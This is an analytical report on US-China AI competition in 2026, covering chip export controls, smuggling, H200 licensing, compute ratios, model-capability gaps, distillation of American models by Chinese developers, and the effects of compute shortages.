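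On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it had deployed technology to track the location of its chips, which could make smuggling harder. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) had recommended this measure the year before. But the Bureau of Industry and Security has had few resources for enforcement. CNAS estimated that smugglers probably made $140 million in profit from three reported cases, while the bureau had about $55 million a year to enforce all its export controls.

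### From the H20 to the H200

American companies can also sell some AI chips to China legally. Nvidia sold almost $18 billion worth of H20s there between early 2024 and April 2025, when the US government began to require a license. Those chips added computing power equal to only about 220,000 H100s.

The license requirement encouraged smuggling. The Financial Times found that more than $1 billion worth of restricted AI chips reached China between April and July 2025. The United States allowed H20 sales again in July, and demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall. Then the Chinese government restricted H20 imports.

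In January 2026 the United States opened the way to a much stronger chip. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed the bureau to consider H200 sales to China case by case. One H200 does nearly seven times as much arithmetic as an H20. The rule, as published in the Federal Register, came with several conditions:

- Nvidia can't ship more H200s to China and Macau than half the number it ships to customers in the United States.
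- The sales can't delay American orders or use foundry capacity that American customers need.
- The buyer has to screen its own customers and keep unauthorized users from reaching the chips remotely.
- The chips have to undergo testing in the United States before export.

The US government also takes a 25% charge on these sales. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) questioned whether the government could enforce the conditions. The limit on how many chips can be sold is fairly easy to check from Nvidia's records. Checking who uses a chip inside a Chinese data center is much harder, because American officials can't enter one freely.

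By November 2026 the United States had approved shipments of nearly 900,000 AI chips, according to Hindustan Times, but those chips did not necessarily reach China. The Chinese government has in effect blocked H200 imports to make companies use Chinese chips. It has made exceptions for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*.

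As of early December 2026, the United States allows H200 sales to China under license, but China keeps most of the chips out. Many are reportedly in storage in Hong Kong, and Beijing could let them in gradually to ease the shortage that the rental rule has made worse. Sales of Blackwell chips to China remain illegal. Several bills in Congress would tighten the controls.

### Should the United States sell AI chips to China?

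Supporters of chip sales to China, including Nvidia, argue that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. A developer who can buy Nvidia chips will keep writing software for CUDA, which will leave Huawei with fewer customers, less money and less help finding faults in its own software. The sales also help pay for Nvidia's research.

Chinese developers prefer Nvidia when they have the choice. Of 22 notable models that CNAS could trace to Chinese developers alone by 2025, only two had been trained on Chinese chips. Blablová and Rahman expected Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years. Shortages are now pushing some of them toward Chinese chips. Unnamed insiders told Hindustan Times that DeepSeek is using Ascend chips to train V5, its next flagship. Beijing has turned away H200s despite the shortage, evidently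 because it believes imports would slow its own chip industry.

Opponents of chip sales to China argue that the sales give it computing power it can't make for itself. If the 900,000 approved chips were all H200s, they would provide about 900,000 H100e, slightly more than Huawei's output for 2026. They would also come with high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei can't get enough of.

H200s sold to China in 2026 would add to its computing power rather than replace Huawei chips, because Huawei already sells all the chips it can make. They could still weaken Huawei over several years by reducing the work that Chinese programmers put into its software, but the Chinese government limits that effect. It can admit enough American chips to ease the shortage at its leading companies and reserve the rest of the market for Huawei. The United States would then have added to China's computing power without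 making China much more dependent on American chips.

For now, the case against selling H200s looks stronger. Sales would immediately give China a large amount of computing power, while its dependence on American chips would develop slowly and only if Beijing allowed it. The case for sales would improve if Huawei had chips it couldn't sell, because Nvidia would then be taking customers from Huawei.

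Writing for CNAS, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed, as a compromise, that the United States rent chips to China rather than sell them. A government can cut off access to a rented chip but can't take back one it has let a Chinese company buy. The November rule is an example of that power. But Chinese developers had already used the rented chips for several years, and the Carnegie Endowment counted at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that had sought restricted American technology through foreign cloud services. Renting therefore lets the United States control future use only if it knows who the customers are and is willing to cut them off.

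These decisions noticeably affect the national gap. In autumn 2026, China had 4.6 million H100e and the United States an assumed 30 million, or about 6.5 times as much. Adding 900,000 H200s to China's total would reduce the ratio to 5.5, while ending all rentals, roughly one million H100e, would raise it to more than eight.

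## How far Chinese AI models trail American ones

By most measurements, the best Chinese models are only three to nine months behind the best American ones, even though China has about a sixth of America's computing power. The gap is short partly because the field moves quickly and partly because Chinese developers can learn from American work.

### Measurements of the gap

In December 2026, the machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka put the gap at about three months, one of the lowest estimates. He used scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis to compare the best closed models on the market with the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download), Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Kimi K3.1 Pro was also the leading Chinese model of any kind, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*.

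Epoch AI's October estimate of a six-to-seven-month gap covers only cybersecurity and compares Zhipu's GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The American and British governments judged Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 to be about six months behind in cyber capabilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. Moonshot had claimed that K3 was comparable to Anthropic's Claude Fable, and Axios covered its July launch in an article titled *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

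80,000 Hours reports that the best Chinese models score about as well overall on dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier. IFP calculates the same gap, as described below. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

All these figures are backward-looking. A three-month gap means that American models reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's level three months before it did, not that China will reach today's American level in three months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this backward-looking gap from the forward-looking one, which nobody can measure until China catches up. The two can differ a lot after a sudden American advance. In late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. If Chinese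 developers need more than three months to gain those 18 points, the forward-looking gap will be longer than the backward-looking one.

The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which raises a model's scores on those tests without making it better at anything else. After Artificial Analysis added tests to its index, including one for how often a model makes things up, Kimi's position worsened slightly.

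Release dates can also understate the American lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their strongest models internal for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds two months to account for this, which would make the average gap about nine months.

It is hard to tell whether the gap is growing. According to NDTV, the UK AI Security Institute found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. After the American rental rule and the releases of November 2026, Tom's Hardware wrote that the gap might reach nine months.

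### From a compute ratio to a lead in months

IFP started with its 16-fold ratio between the compute of leading American and leading Chinese developers. According to ChinaTalk, IFP then used the historical relationship between compute and capability to convert this ratio into an American lead of about 13 months. Finally, it estimated that Chinese developers recover half of that lead, or 6.5 months, through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs.

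The published numbers fit a simple formula. Effective compute is the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, so it grows when developers get more chips and also when they find better ways to use them. If the leaders' effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, then:

lead in years = ln(16) ÷ ln(*g*)

A 16-fold advantage in effective compute amounts to a 13-month lead only if effective compute grows about 13-fold a year (*g* ≈ 13), doubling every 3.25 months. Sixteen-fold growth is four doublings, which take 13 months.

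This is the main reason a large compute gap can coexist with a small gap in models. If progress came only from new chips, which have been increasing computing power about 2.5-fold a year, a 16-fold advantage would amount to a three-year lead. The other factor of about five has to come from better methods and from companies devoting more of their chips to building models.

The formula also explains why 80,000 Hours says distillation helps Chinese developers as much as having four times as many chips would. Four times as many chips would cut the American advantage from 16-fold to fourfold, which is two doublings, or 6.5 months.

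The result depends on the growth rate and the compute ratio used. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts the American advantage at about sevenfold, close to the ratio of the two countries' total compute.

| Annual growth in effective compute | Lead from a 16-fold advantage | Lead from a 7-fold advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 21 months | 15 months |
| 10-fold | 14 months | 10 months |
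| 13-fold | 13 months | 9 months |
| 30-fold | 10 months | 7 months |

The 16-fold ratio is probably better for this purpose, because it compares only the developers of leading models. But the bottom right corner of the table matches the observed gap without any distillation. So the size of the gap alone can't show how much distillation contributes.

The formula also assumes that both countries' developers have the same methods at the same time and devote the same share of their compute to their best models. The predicted lead would grow by 3.25 months if Chinese methods were half as efficient as American ones, and shrink by the same amount if they were twice as efficient.

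### How distillation works

A developer distills a stronger model by sending it many questions, recording the answers, and training its own model to produce similar ones. If the stronger model's output also includes its reasoning, the weaker model can learn the steps as well as the result.

Copying a stronger model's solutions saves compute because that model's developer has already used the compute needed to find solutions that work. American companies now teach their models difficult skills mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. A model that solves a certain kind of problem once in 200 tries has to write about 200,000 answers to get 1,000 successes. If training on copied solutions first raises its success rate to one in five, it needs only 5,000.

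The example also helps resolve a disagreement about how much distillation matters. In *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) writes from experience at the AI company Zyphra that distilled data mostly gives a model its start, and that the big improvements come from reinforcement learning afterward. Distillation can still matter a great deal if this is right, because a good start may be a small part of the training and yet greatly reduce the computing power the rest requires.

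IFP based its estimate of 6.5 months partly on DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model. In one experiment, a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. That is a large gain, but the small model was far weaker than the one it learned from. A Chinese model that is already close to the American frontier has less to learn from each example, so this result is weak support for IFP's estimate.

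Like IFP, Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation. However, there are so few experiments to draw on that their agreement may not mean much.

Chinese companies collect the outputs of American models on a large scale. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five of them had gathered more than 180 million messages from its models in five months, including 151 million by Alibaba. The benefit to them is less clear. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* examined an earlier Anthropic disclosure about three Chinese developers and judged the likely impact of their campaigns to be very mixed.

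The practice also extends well beyond the leading laboratories. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found companies and universities using American models to train small models for industry, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The small models can't do everything the American models can, but they are cheap to run.

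#### Moonshot's denial

Moonshot denies that distillation produced the gains in Kimi K3 and credits changes to the model's architecture, according to VOA. The White House says Moonshot used banned American chips in Thailand and data taken illicitly from American laboratories to train K3. OpenAI has linked people associated with Moonshot to an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning.

Nobody outside Moonshot can separate the effect of a better architecture from the effect of distilled data. A better architecture makes pretraining more efficient, while distilled data mostly helps in post-training, so Moonshot could have made a real advance in pretraining and copied from other models in post-training.

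Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that measures against distillation will hit certain Chinese developers sooner, because they affect the post-training behind intermediate releases. He said limits on rented compute will have a major effect on the large pretraining runs that new flagship models need. In his account, distillation is only part of what keeps Chinese developers close to American ones.

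Some companies also depend on distillation more than others. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* argues that independent developers distill because they lack good data, while those inside large technology companies can draw on data from the rest of the business. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July 2026 that the company would not distill other companies' models. He argued that copying could narrow the gap but would make it hard to overtake anyone, and acknowledged that ByteDance was falling behind because of this policy. Another reported motive, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, was to avoid angering the White House.

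#### What happens if the copying stops

American companies are now making distillation much harder, which should test these claims. Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect suspicious use. Anthropic says early evidence suggests it has cut the amount of data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, at a possible cost of 5 to 7% of its revenue. If IFP is right and the measures keep working, the gap should widen toward 13 months.

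Measures to stop Chinese developers from copying American models may not keep working. Chinese resellers offer access to Claude through foreign accounts, and some sell their customers' questions and Claude's answers as training data. Researchers have also trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Coding is especially hard to protect because customers have to see which files the model edits and which tests it runs. Chinese developers can copy those actions and check the resulting code themselves.

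### Following costs less than leading

Distillation is only one way Chinese developers benefit from being second. ChinaTalk compares them to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream. A company that waits a few months can read about a new technique, hire someone who has used it, or buy training data and practice environments for far less than the first buyer paid.

Knowing that something is possible also helps laboratories catch up. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that several laboratories built reasoning models soon after OpenAI released the first one. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

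The potential savings are large because most research compute goes into finding out what works. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on the final training runs of the models it released. A follower that paid for the same final runs but skipped four fifths of the other work would spend $1.4 billion, or 28% as much. By the formula above, that saving would shrink a 16-fold disadvantage in compute to 4.5-fold and the lead from 13 months to seven.

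The four-fifths figure is invented, but the example shows that the fewer resources needed to follow than to lead could explain the observed gap about as well as distillation does. The two effects can't simply be added together, because distillation is one way to avoid the search.

More efficient methods are a weaker explanation. Chinese developers have made important advances, such as DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs for long texts. DW quotes the view that American chip curbs forced Chinese laboratories to be "more creative and efficient". But American developers can adopt published Chinese methods. Anson Ho of Epoch AI sees little reason to expect laboratories with less compute to find improvements faster, because they can run fewer experiments.

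IFP's 16-fold ratio already includes rented chips, so they don't explain why the gap is shorter than 13 months. If rentals supply a third of the compute China can use for frontier training, losing them all would raise the ratio to 24-fold and add about two months to the predicted lead.

### What the shortage does to Chinese developers

Chinese executives don't claim to have caught up. At a Beijing conference in January 2026, Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, said it was possible that "the gap is actually widening". Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of beating OpenAI at "20% or less", according to TheWhiteBox's *US China War Guide for 2026 Part Two*. Tang was more hopeful about the longer term. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that he is confident in younger researchers, provided they face less pressure to keep delivering products.

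A company short of chips can partly make up for it in training by putting most of those it has into one model, but this is getting harder as post-training takes a larger share of compute. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organization GovAI, cites SemiAnalysis estimates that pretraining's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute fell from 67% in early 2024 to a projected 7% in late 2026, while post-training's rose from 5% to 55%. A rival with a sixteenth of their compute could nearly match their pretraining by using all its chips, but would have none left for post-training. Post-training is also the stage where distillation helps most.

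Tencent warned in late 2026 that training of its Hunyuan models would slow, which suggests that this limit affects even large companies. Zhipu's GLM-5.5, expected in November, is also late. According to VOA, one of Reuters' sources said the new American restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rental rule took effect only a week before Reuters reported the delay, so it may not have caused the original delay. A person familiar with Moonshot said its major releases could go from six months apart to more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas compute.

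The effect of the computing shortage on experiments is harder to see. Qian writes that researchers in China have less freedom to test new ideas, which makes it harder to recruit from American laboratories, where pay is also about eight times as high. A developer can skip many experiments while it is following another's work, so running fewer of them would mainly hold Chinese developers back if they tried to take the lead.

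AI companies need chips to generate every answer, and copying doesn't remove that need. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* argues that V4's low price didn't matter if DeepSeek couldn't serve it to many customers. Moonshot reportedly stopped accepting new subscribers after K3 came out, according to *The Nvidia Scandal Could Help America Win the AI Race*, an investment newsletter article from Banyan Hill. Alibaba expects its own chip shortage to worsen over the next two years. Turning customers away also leaves companies less money for chips, and China's six leading AI companies together earn only about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic.

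### How much does total compute matter?

Heim argues in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) that export controls can constrain a whole AI industry more easily than a single training run. The evidence from 2026 mostly supports him, since Chinese developers kept producing models within months of the frontier but struggled to serve them to users.

Total compute could also start to have a larger effect on model quality. A country with equally good models and 6.5 times the compute can run roughly 6.5 times as many AI agents, and some of those agents can do AI research. Chinese researchers told Hindustan Times that if models begin to build their own successors, doing so may require infrastructure that companies relying on distillation won't have.

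Others think the shortfall matters less because China is competing on adoption. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) accepts that American models have a narrow lead but warns that open models and low prices could win Chinese developers the larger user base and influence over technical standards. The Chinese government's AI Plus program, which Kyle Chan described to a House committee in April 2026, promotes AI in manufacturing, health care and public services, where much of the work doesn't need the best model.

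The usage data partly support this view. During 2025, Chinese open models rose from 1.2% to 30% of use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, according to the Atlantic Council's *AI innovation*. They also overtook American open models in downloads on Hugging Face. The Atlantic Council calls the 30% a share of global AI use, but OpenRouter's customers are only part of the market, and a download doesn't show that anyone uses the model. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many a week.

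Open models partly get around the chip shortage, because a company in Brazil or Germany that downloads Moonshot's Kimi runs it on its own hardware. Moonshot can gain users abroad without having the chips to serve them, though it earns little from them. Inside China, somebody still has to supply the chips. A small model that needs a fifth as much computing per answer would let the same chips serve five times as many requests, but American companies can use small models too.

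The adoption argument is therefore strongest for routine work, where a cheap model from six months ago is good enough. It is much weaker for hacking, advanced software and AI research, where a few months' lead can matter and users can put almost any number of extra agents to work.
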